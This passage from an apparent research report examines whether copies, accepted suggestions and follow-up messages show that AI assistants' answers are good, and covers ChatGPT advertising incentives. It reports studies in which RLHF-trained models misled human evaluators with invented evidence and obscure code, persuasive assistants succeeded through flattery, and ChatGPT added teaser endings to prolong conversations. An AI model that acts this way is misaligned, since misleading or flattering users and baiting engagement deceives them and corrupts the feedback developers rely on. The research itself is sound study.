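### Consequences outside the product

A video has most of its effect on a viewer while she is watching, but an answer's consequences usually come after the user has copied it somewhere else. In the trademark dispute that ended in a default judgment in February 2026, the invented citations caused harm in court, and a record of the lawyer's chats would have shown only that the lawyer kept coming back for another review. Assistants connected to a user's files or code can have access to more of what happens afterward, but a developer who relies on chat records has to judge the answer before anyone knows how it turned out.

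OpenAI has a partial solution to this problem for advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes tools that let advertisers report what people do on their sites after seeing or clicking an ad. An advertiser can learn whether an ad for accounting software led to a sale. The treasurer has no similar way to report three weeks later that her totals were wrong. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but did not explain how.

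The kind of harm differs too. Lost hours are a large part of the harm from a feed, so if time spent fell, the company would have some reason to think the problem was shrinking. Overreliance on an assistant usually saves time. The treasurer finishes sooner if she doesn't check the formula, and even sooner if she no longer tries to write one herself. Misplaced trust and lost skill can therefore grow while sessions get shorter. The break reminders OpenAI introduced in August 2025 appear only during long sessions, so they wouldn't reach someone who accepts a wrong answer in 30 seconds.

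### Subscriptions and usage pricing

The business model is often the main reason for expecting assistants to turn out differently from feeds. Most feeds make money from advertising, so each additional minute of use can bring in more. A customer on a flat subscription pays the same however much she uses the assistant, and every message uses computing power that the company has to pay for. Contrary Research's *Artificial Influence* claims that some users of coding tools have run up costs of over $35,000 in a month while paying $200. This claim comes from an investment firm's research page and describes extreme cases, but it is plausible that heavy users can cost a company more than they pay.

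The argument overlooks renewals. Let *P* be the monthly price, *c* the cost of a message, *m* the number of messages per month and *r* the probability that the customer renews each month. She then stays for 1/(1 − r) months on average, and the company's expected profit from her is:

Profit per customer = (P − cm)/(1 − r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month, sends 300 messages a month that cost the company two cents each, and has a 90% chance of renewing each month. The company makes $14 a month for an average of ten months, or $140. If a new version leads her to send 100 more messages a month, the monthly profit falls to $12, but the company still makes about $140 if her chance of renewing rises to 91.4%. A small gain in renewals can therefore pay for a large increase in use.

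A flat subscription therefore gives a company reason to discourage messages that don't make renewal more likely, and to encourage whatever makes people feel they can't do without the product. OpenAI presents this incentive as benign, arguing that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul." Good answers do keep people subscribed, but so does dependence, such as when a user has forgotten how to write a formula without ChatGPT.

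Message limits on the cheaper plans add a second incentive. ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, offers more messages than the free plan, so free users who keep reaching the limit have a reason to pay. Their extra messages cost OpenAI money but may lead them to subscribe.

Usage pricing, in which the customer pays for the amount of text processed, has the opposite immediate effect, because longer answers and conversations bring in more revenue. Shirali makes this point about charging per call. However, the customer is often a business, which can audit what it gets. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims could have staff check 200 decisions a month and compare the error rate with a competitor's. This should make the problem milder, but only if buyers check the work. A buyer that only counts how many claims the system closes is also relying on a proxy for quality.

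### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had previously said he disliked the idea on aesthetic grounds and had warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports a total of 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers.

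The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, but most users are on those plans. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays Bloomberg, gives company figures from December of over 100 million paying subscribers and more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Only about one user in twelve pays, and some paying users are on Go and also see ads.

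OpenAI has said repeatedly that time spent is not its goal, though the evidence here is all the company's own account. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises that ads don't influence answers. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for the ads business, told AdExchanger in *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the company isn't using ads to keep people on the platform longer. A separate language model summarises the conversation and looks for suitable ads, which then compete in an auction. The system can also show no ad, which OpenAI's engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

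Even so, advertising changes what a message is worth to the company. In Digiday's *Our best offer*, ad buyers described a user asking a question and getting an answer with an ad, then asking a follow-up and getting another ad. If *a* is the average advertising income from a message, the company's profit from a free user is (a − c)m. The company loses money on every message without ads, but once *a* exceeds *c*, it profits from each extra message, as a feed does.

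It's unclear whether ChatGPT has reached that point. In August, when OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users, its advertising revenue was less than a dollar a year per user. Many of those users had ad-free plans or lived in countries without ads, so the figure for those who saw ads was higher. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year at the American price. For now, OpenAI probably gains more when a free user subscribes than when she sends a few more messages.

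In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for outcomes such as sales, which gives OpenAI less reason to prolong idle conversations. It also gives OpenAI a reason to want people to make buying decisions inside ChatGPT and to trust what they read there. Digiday's *'Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place'* explains that the ads are valuable because users believe the answers aren't for sale, so too many ads would damage the trust that advertisers are paying for. This restrains OpenAI, but it protects users' trust whether or not the answers deserve it. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that ads had no effect on its consumer trust metrics, which is reassuring about the ads but doesn't show that people trusted the right answers.

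Ads could still affect answers even if the two models are kept separate. If OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT's answers and chose the one that brought in more total revenue, advertising would influence how answers were written, even with no ads in them. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, which would rule this out if it applies to every release decision. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model. The audits would also need to cover the measures used in A/B tests.

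Commercial pressure on these promises is likely to grow. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* mentions a revenue target of $2.5 billion and cites privacy promises that Facebook broke. OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in dots, although it says it doesn't use information from that assistant to target ads. If an assistant both recommends and buys products, it would be much harder to keep ads visibly separate from answers.

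### Companion products

Most of the reasons for optimism depend on the user having a task. Companion products such as Replika and Character.AI offer conversation with an artificial character, and people come for the conversation itself. There is no finished job to end the session, no output to test and usually no business buyer to check the results. A long session might mean that a lonely person had a good evening or that she put off calling a friend. Using a companion product is much closer to scrolling a feed, and the model of impulsive and reflective preferences fits it better than it fits the treasurer's spreadsheet.

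The signal is better in one respect than it is for task assistants, because the user knows whether she enjoyed a conversation but may not know whether a formula was right. But she is a poorer judge of how months of such conversations affect her other relationships, and a subscription gives the company a reason to strengthen her attachment.

People can use the same product in both ways. Someone may ask ChatGPT for a formula and later talk to it about a divorce. OpenAI has acknowledged that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. The large share of messages unrelated to work doesn't show how common emotional conversations are, since it also includes recipes and homework. To interpret session length, a developer would have to separate conversations by purpose, because a product-wide total would mix long sessions that people wanted with sessions that ran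 long because the assistant failed.

### The differences compared

| Feature | Effect on the proxy problem | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user arrives with a task | Milder | Moderate: usage data show types of request, not how definite the aim was |
| Success often ends the session | Milder for session length, no help with return visits | Moderate for search, by analogy for assistants |
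| Users can test some outputs | Milder where a test covers the likely errors | Argument only |
| Users object in words | Milder for errors they notice | Weak: a theoretical model and experience with feeds |
| Business buyers can audit results | Milder if they do | Argument only |
| Messages cost money under a flat subscription | Milder for idle use, possibly worse for dependence | Argument only |
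| Advertising pays for use | Worse | Weak: ad buyers report more ads after follow-ups, but nobody has shown an effect on answers |
| The system writes the content | Worse, though it also allows better answers | Argument only |
| The conversation is private | Worse | Argument only |
| Memory adapts answers to one person | Worse for retention as a signal | Argument only |
| Consequences fall outside the product | Worse | Weak: individual cases |
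| The user can't judge the answer | Worse | Weak: one experiment with another possible explanation |
| The harm is misplaced trust or lost skill | Worse, because time spent can fall as harm grows | Argument only |
| The product offers companionship | Worse than for task assistants, and closer to a feed | Argument only |

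## Does accepting or copying an answer show that it was good?

When the treasurer copies a formula, she is usually about to use it, which is the main argument for treating a copy, or an accepted code suggestion, as a sign that an answer was good. Someone may press thumbs-up to be friendly, but few people would paste a formula into their accounts for that reason. A copy can also be linked to one answer, whereas a return visit the next day could be due to any of several. Developers can record copies with almost no effort or expense.

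Coding assistants collect a great deal of this data. As a programmer types, the assistant shows a suggestion, and she presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. In early 2022, GitHub Copilot users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw, an average of more than 31 a day per user.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

GitHub's own researchers provided the best-known evidence in favour of acceptance rate. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed 17,420 people who were trying a preview of Copilot, and matched 2,047 survey replies to four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated 12 statements about their work on a five-point scale, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings. Acceptance rate correlated with this average at 0.24. No other usage measure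 correlated more strongly, including the amount of accepted code per hour and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged some minutes later.

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between developers, and Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring. They measured perceived productivity rather than how much work people got done, because counts of output miss much of what programmers do. But the acceptance rate and the productivity rating came from the same person, and someone who is enthusiastic about Copilot may accept more suggestions and also report being more productive, even if she finishes no sooner. The paper cites a comparison with 25 participants in which the time people took had no significant correlation with their survey answers. It also cites a survey in which developers tolerated wrong suggestions and sometimes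 valued them, perhaps because fixing a flawed draft can be easier than starting from scratch.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve programming tasks. Some had no AI help, and the others had one of several models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat window. Two of the models were a larger and a smaller version of CodeLlama. People with no AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the larger CodeLlama were 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller one were 10 seconds slower. Yet programmers accepted only 5% of the larger model's code completions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, and rated the larger model as less helpful.

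Chance could explain both the 64-second saving and the gap in acceptance. The result from the chat window is firmer. People with the larger model were about 23% faster than people with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%), but they copied code from about the same share of replies (27%, against 29% for the smaller model). Copy counts would therefore have given a developer no reason to pick the model that made people faster. Acceptance rates were still somewhat informative, since GPT-3.5 saved the most time and also had the highest acceptance rate.

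Participants' comments suggest why the larger model did badly. Many said its completions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Some of the variation in acceptance had even less to do with code quality. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. They were also three to ten times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested than an unprompted one. A tool that made suggestions only on request would probably have a much higher acceptance rate with the same model.

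Companies can raise the acceptance rate in similar ways. JetBrains (2025), which makes code editors, lists a higher acceptance rate among its targets for code completion. It added a small filter model trained on anonymised usage logs, rather than retraining its language model. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27. If a filter hides 40 of the suggestions, including three that users would have accepted, users accept 24 of the remaining 60. The rate rises from 27% to 40%, although none of the remaining suggestions has improved. Users may still be better off, as several participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study complained that constant suggestions interrupted their thinking. JetBrains also aims to maintain the share of code that the tool completes, which limits how much a filter can hide. But the company doesn't store users' code, so it can't examine the suggestions that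 went wrong.

GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now relies less heavily on acceptance rate and tracks several other measures, including how much accepted code users keep.

### Estimating what users liked from what they copied

A chat window has no equivalent of typing past a suggestion. Most answers get no recorded reaction, and a developer who wants to train on copies has to decide what the missing ones mean. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for this problem. Several of the researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They model a copy as the product of two things the developer can't see:

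Y = Y* × T

*Y* is 1 if the user copied the answer, *Y\** is 1 if she liked it, and *T* is 1 if she was inclined to act on her opinion. Each is 0 otherwise. She therefore copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act on that opinion. The values of *Y\** and *T* divide the answers into four groups.

| Did she like it? (*Y\**) | Was she inclined to act? (*T*) | Copy recorded? (*Y*) | Example |
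|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She pastes a formula she is happy with |
| Yes | No | No | She enjoys a reply about her holiday and reads on |
| No | Yes | No | She wanted a formula but decides against this one |
| No | No | No | She is bored by a reply that she would never have copied anyway |

Three of the four groups look the same in the log, which causes two problems. First, the developer has no certain examples of disliked answers, because an uncopied answer may have been good. Second, there is selection bias, because some kinds of answer are much more likely than others to be copied when people like them. People often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question into a document, but rarely copy part of an open conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

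Suppose, with invented numbers, that users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of conversational ones. They copy 75% of the factual answers they like, 5% of the conversational answers they like, and none of the answers they dislike. They therefore copy 60% of all factual answers and 4% of all conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad would estimate that factual answers are 15 times as likely to be good. An assistant trained on its scores might learn to respond to a user talking about a difficult week with a tidy list that looks worth copying.

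ImplicitRM trains two estimators on top of a language model. One estimates the probability *p* that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates the probability *t* that she is inclined to act. The method counts every copied answer as liked. For an uncopied answer, it works out the probability that she liked it anyway:

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

When *p* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.75, there is a 50% chance that the user liked an uncopied factual answer. For an uncopied conversational answer, where *t* is 0.05, the chance is about 79%. The method counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked in these proportions. Among 100 factual answers, the 60 copied ones plus half of the other 40 make 80 liked answers. Among 100 conversational answers, the 4 copied ones plus 79% of the other 96 also make about 80, so the correction removes the false difference between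 the two kinds of answer.

The developer doesn't know *p* or *t* in advance, so ImplicitRM starts with rough estimates, uses them to calculate the proportions, updates both estimators and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proportions match the true probabilities, the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one the developer would use if every user's preference were visible.

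This condition is hard to meet because a copy rate gives only the product of *p* and *t*. A rate of 60% could mean that users like 80% of answers and act on three-quarters of those, or that they like every answer and act on 60%. The method needs other information to distinguish these cases, such as how the two estimators generalise across similar answers. The proof assumes that the method has already distinguished them.

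Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers. They used R² to measure how well it predicted the ratings, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset and what its ratings measure | Every uncopied answer treated as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
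| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The method improves on the simplest approach by a large margin, but on the best rival only modestly. Removing either part of the correction lowered R² on the safety dataset to between 0.65 and 0.68. The method helped most when copying was rare. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the simplest approach was about 0.65 when a tenth of liked answers led to a copy, and about 0.10 when nine-tenths did. That is encouraging for chat products, where users presumably don't copy most answers.

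### What the correction leaves out

ImplicitRM estimates whether users liked an answer, not whether it was correct. It counts every answer they copied as a certain success and reconsiders only the ones they didn't copy. If the treasurer is pleased with a formula that leaves out March and copies it, the method counts that formula as a success.

The formula also assumes that users never copy an answer they dislike, because *Y* must be 0 whenever *Y\** is 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and mention accidental clicks, but people also copy bad answers on purpose. A user might paste a suspicious legal citation into a search engine to check whether the case exists, or send a colleague a ridiculous reply as a joke. ImplicitRM would record either copy as approval of the answer.

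Most importantly, nobody in the experiments copied anything. The researchers converted explicit ratings from the datasets into likes and dislikes, then randomly chose which liked answers would count as copied. The simulated copies therefore followed Y = Y* × T exactly. The tests show that the method can reverse a process it already assumes, but not how closely real copying follows the formula. Even under these favourable conditions, ImplicitRM explained less than a third of the variation in helpfulness on HelpSteer.

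The same caution applies to the researchers' final experiment, which used the reward models to train two small language models to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one model's safety score rose to 0.93 with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.84 when uncopied answers counted as disliked. But the experiment simulated copying from ratings of how harmful each answer was. Real users don't necessarily prefer less harmful answers, since someone who asks for help with a scam and gets it would presumably copy the answer.

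### Two models with different acceptance rates

A developer could completely solve the problem of missing copies and still choose the worse model. Suppose users accept every correct answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss. Model A is right 80% of the time and indicates when it is unsure, so users catch 60% of its errors. Model B is right 75% of the time, but its answers are so polished that users catch only 20% of its errors. Users would then accept 88% of A's answers and 95% of B's, so a developer who chose by acceptance rate would pick B, even though it is right less often.

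| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong answers | 20% | 25% |
| Share of wrong answers that users catch | 60% | 20% |
| All answers accepted | 88% | 95% |
| Answers that are accepted and wrong | 8% | 20% |

A developer who compares acceptance rates will choose Model B, even though its users get fewer correct answers and act on two and a half times as many wrong ones. ImplicitRM wouldn't change the choice, since users like 95% of Model B's answers when they accept them.

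If *c* is the share of answers that are correct and *d* is the share of errors that users catch, then:

Acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − c)d

The acceptance rate falls only when users catch an error, so a developer can raise it either by making fewer errors or by making them harder to notice. If users caught the same share of both models' errors, the more accurate model would have the higher acceptance rate. In this example, Model B has the higher rate as long as users catch fewer than 48% of its errors. Without becoming more polished, Model A would have to be right almost 92% of the time to match Model B's rate.

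The incentive to fix errors also weakens as users miss more of them. For Model A, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 points to the acceptance rate. For Model B, it adds only 0.2, because users accept most of its wrong answers anyway.

The assumption that users accept every correct answer favors Model A, because its warnings might also make them reject some correct answers. If they rejected 5% of its correct answers, its acceptance rate would fall to 84%. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots to search for information, warns that rejecting correct answers can be as harmful as accepting wrong ones, so a developer has good reason to reduce such rejections. But the acceptance rate rises by the same amount whether a user stops rejecting a correct answer or a wrong one.

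### How many errors do people catch?

The example depends on users catching far fewer errors when answers are polished. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can have this effect without anyone intending it. In one of the two tasks, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

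For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements.

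Training raised approval in all three cases, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues measured how well people caught errors by looking only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
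| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

These changes are smaller than the invented fall from 60% to 20%, but Model B would still have the higher acceptance rate in all three cases if Model A had the catch rate from before training, Model B had the one from after it, and their accuracy stayed at 80% and 75%. In programming, Model B would lead by only about one percentage point.

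The trained models misled people in several ways. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while an earlier version that failed the evaluator's first test had passed 58% of the full set.

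The evaluators weren't simply paying less attention, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

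This experiment is the closest match to the two-model example, but it didn't test acceptance logs. The evaluators gave deliberate verdicts under a time limit, and nobody trained a model on what users copied. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now several years old. Current models make fewer errors on tasks like these, but the remaining errors may be easier or harder for people to catch. A user with more than ten minutes could do better than the evaluators, and one who only glances at an answer would probably do worse.

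Even an answer's length can affect how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers varied the length, longer explanations made people more confident even though the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. But more confidence doesn't necessarily lead to more copying. Programmers in the RealHumanEval study often found long explanations annoying and asked for the code alone.

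Steyvers and colleagues also show that a model can do what Model A does. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which is a reasonable indication of whether its choice is correct. The researchers prompted the models to write explanations that opened with low, medium or high certainty. When the wording matched that probability, people's confidence came closer to the model's own, and they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice part, participants also answered the questions themselves with the model's help, but the main measures compare people's confidence with the model's accuracy, so they don't show how often people would have used an answer. If people use fewer of the answers they doubt, though, a developer who adds such wording will help users and see the acceptance rate fall.

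### Do people learn which assistant to trust?

Repeated use might solve the problem if users learn that an assistant is unreliable and stop accepting its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. For the first four discussions, the researchers told some AI assistants to argue for the right answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much influence the assistant had after being consistently right or wrong.

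Some participants saw the correct answer after every discussion, and they learned quickly. Assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, assistants that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and those that had always been right 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People relied on the assistant heavily from the start rather than gaining trust with experience, and they relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

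The 48% is not an estimate of how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use, because the researchers told the assistants to be persuasive and chose questions that most people found difficult and weren't sure about. When students tried the questions in an earlier trial, they got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Real assistants are right far more often and don't usually try to mislead anyone. The difference that feedback made does carry over to everyday use. Users get this kind of feedback when they can check an answer against something else, such as a bank statement. Those who can't may be no better informed after accepting a hundred answers than after accepting one.

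In the conversations, flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success. If the same holds for ordinary users, a model trained to get its answers accepted could learn to flatter them without becoming more accurate.

People also accept answers too readily when no opponent is trying to persuade them. *The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which people researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. Those with the AI tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong.

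*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* studied 77 people as they did three tasks with a chatbot set up to make plausible mistakes, and counted how many of the mistakes ended up in their work. In one task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot gave them false admission prices and suggested attractions that weren't in the city. Those who kept many of the mistakes typically copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Those who kept few did so one to three times a minute, and sometimes changed what they had pasted.

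In the trip-planning task, a developer who counted copies would have given the most weight to the people who were checking least. This pattern comes from clusters of similar behaviour in a small group, and it didn't appear in the other two tasks. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might be cut if they didn't take the experiment seriously, which may have encouraged copying. Still, the pattern suggests that copying is more informative when the developer can see what the user does with the text afterwards. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model's output can be partly correct, and a user who pastes a paragraph and deletes two false prices has judged it more precisely than a count of copies can show. The researchers saw those deletions because they had installed software in the participants' browsers, but the maker of a chatbot usually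 sees only that the text was copied.

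## Does a follow-up question show satisfaction, failure or dependence?

After a user copies an answer, the next thing a chatbot's developer can see is her next message, but many users don't send one. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which someone asked an assistant about a purchase, and in 49 of them the user wrote nothing more about it. In 23 cases the conversation contained more than one user message, but only 18 included a later message about the purchase. Counting every longer conversation as a relevant follow-up would have overstated the total by 28%. The sample is small, but any developer who counts messages has to identify the relevant ones before interpreting them.

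### Four reasons to write again

When the treasurer asked how to make her formula skip blank rows, she may have been pleased with it and wanted it to do more, or blank rows may have broken it. A follow-up about an answer can have at least four meanings:

- Interest: the formula works, and she asks whether she can also show the fees as a chart.
- Repair: the formula fails, and she writes "no, that column is text."
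- A need the assistant created: the answer ends by mentioning a common mistake that throws off totals like hers, without naming it, so she asks what it is.
- Habit: she needs the formula for April instead of March. A year ago she would have changed the month herself, but now she asks the assistant.

A developer has reason to favour an answer if the user follows up out of interest, and to avoid it if she follows up to fix a problem with it. If the assistant created the need for the follow-up, the developer should change how the answer ends. The developer learns very little about the answer from a follow-up asked out of habit, because the user might have asked the same thing after any answer.

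### What a reward for any reply selects

The simplest approach ignores these differences and treats every reply as a success. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) compared this signal with several others, using 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a message would produce it. BlenderBot then drafted 20 candidate messages, and the researchers kept the one the classifier scored highest.

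Crowdworkers compared these messages with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each message was controversial or unfriendly. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Signal the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
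| The reply has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| The reply isn't negative and has at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13% | 6% |
| The reply is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| The reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing messages by whether users would reply didn't make the messages better liked, and it produced the most controversy. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative message may goad the user into replying again. The 20-word signal had the largest lead in crowdworkers' votes, but it also produced more unfriendly messages, which wouldn't have been clear from the votes alone. Choosing messages for joyful replies was safer, although it might also steer a chatbot away from serious subjects. All the signals made BlenderBot ask for information more often, in 41 to 60% of messages compared with 33% before.

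BlenderBot was a small model built for social chat and is long out of date, but Han and colleagues still mention continued conversation as a possible signal.

A task assistant can get more replies without provoking anyone, by leaving out part of an answer. Suppose a complete answer to the treasurer gives her the formula and a warning about blank rows, and 20% of users reply to it. A partial answer gives only the formula and offers to explain a common mistake, and 60% reply. If the developer gives one point for each reply, the complete answer averages 0.2 points and the partial answer averages 0.6.

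If β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model, the standard form of reinforcement learning ends at:

New odds of a partial answer = old odds × e^((0.6 − 0.2)/β)

If the original model gave the partial answer 5% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model gives it about 75% of the time. Of every 100 users who receive the partial answer, 40 leave without the warning, even if everyone who replies gets it. In the log, those 40 look like cases of good abandonment.

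*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a real test of a shopping assistant that used a similar measure. The developers measured success by engagement, which they defined as the number of rounds of conversation in a session. In an A/B test, a new version asked shoppers for more detail about what they wanted instead of pushing products. The questions may have led to better recommendations, but the clearest result was longer conversations. Purchases also rose, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

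Conversations can also continue for reasons that should worry developers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These correlations come from unusually heavy users and don't show that the messages caused the extra length, but rewarding continuation would still favour such messages.

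### Offers and teasers in ChatGPT

Some closing offers are legitimate because they ask for information the assistant can't get any other way. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.1 includes a sample answer about stress that ends with an offer to tailor the advice if the user says what kind of stress it is. A coding agent that asks which of two files to change also needs the user's answer.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in assistants, tests for the other kind of ending. A language model judges whether an answer contains "engagement hooks", tactics that extend the conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. These include cliffhangers (such as "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once"), unresolved threads, remarks that make the user feel guilty for being away, and invitations to return that aren't tied to any task. The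 test examines the assistant's answer rather than the user's reply, so it can identify a created need before the user responds.

In March 2026, many ChatGPT users complained about endings of this kind. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected examples from Reddit and elsewhere. One answer ended by asking whether the user wanted to know the one thing doctors never think to check. Another offered a 30-second trick for baked ribs. Users said the assistant apologised when they told it to stop, then did it again.

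One user sent the same message several times to get the promised "one trick" and received a different trick each time. If this was typical, the assistant wrote the promise first and came up with a trick only when the user asked, rather than holding back a particular fact. Another user said that in long conversations, the teasers eventually offered things that had already been covered.

ChatGPT can follow a good answer with a teaser for another topic. TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* describes a complete and helpful explanation of heart valve surgery, followed by a list of further topics. One was which celebrities had had the surgery, and ChatGPT added that there were quite a few. The writer hadn't wondered about this until then, and warns that such a prompt could easily take up half an hour of a reader's time. A developer would see a good answer and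 an interested user, and might conclude that the answer, rather than the teaser, had produced the interest. ChatGPT's mobile app had a switch for turning off follow-up suggestions. On the website, the writer had to add a custom instruction, which made the suggestions less frequent but didn't stop them.

Most of the users in elDiarioAR's report blamed GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had released on March 3, and many suspected a connection with advertising. OpenAI didn't answer the newspaper's questions. On March 16, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to the model that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The company had accepted within two weeks that the phrasing was a fault, but it didn't explain the cause in its announcement.

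A reward for continuation could produce these endings, but so could other causes. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors* that OpenAI traced the metaphors to a reward meant for a playful "Nerdy" personality. The habit then spread to answers that didn't use that personality. Teasers might similarly have come from a reward for sounding friendly or curious. The complaints show that a widely used assistant acquired the behaviour, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI rewarded it for getting replies.

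### Separating repair from everything else

Most methods for learning from users' next messages try to identify complaints. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to sort these messages into "refinements", which try to fix a failed answer and count as negative, and "follow-ups", which show that the user achieved her goal and count as positive. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make answers that lead to refinements less likely.

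The result depends on how the developer uses the two classes. In the treasurer's case, suppose 5 of the 20 replies to the complete answer and 10 of the 60 replies to the partial answer are refinements.

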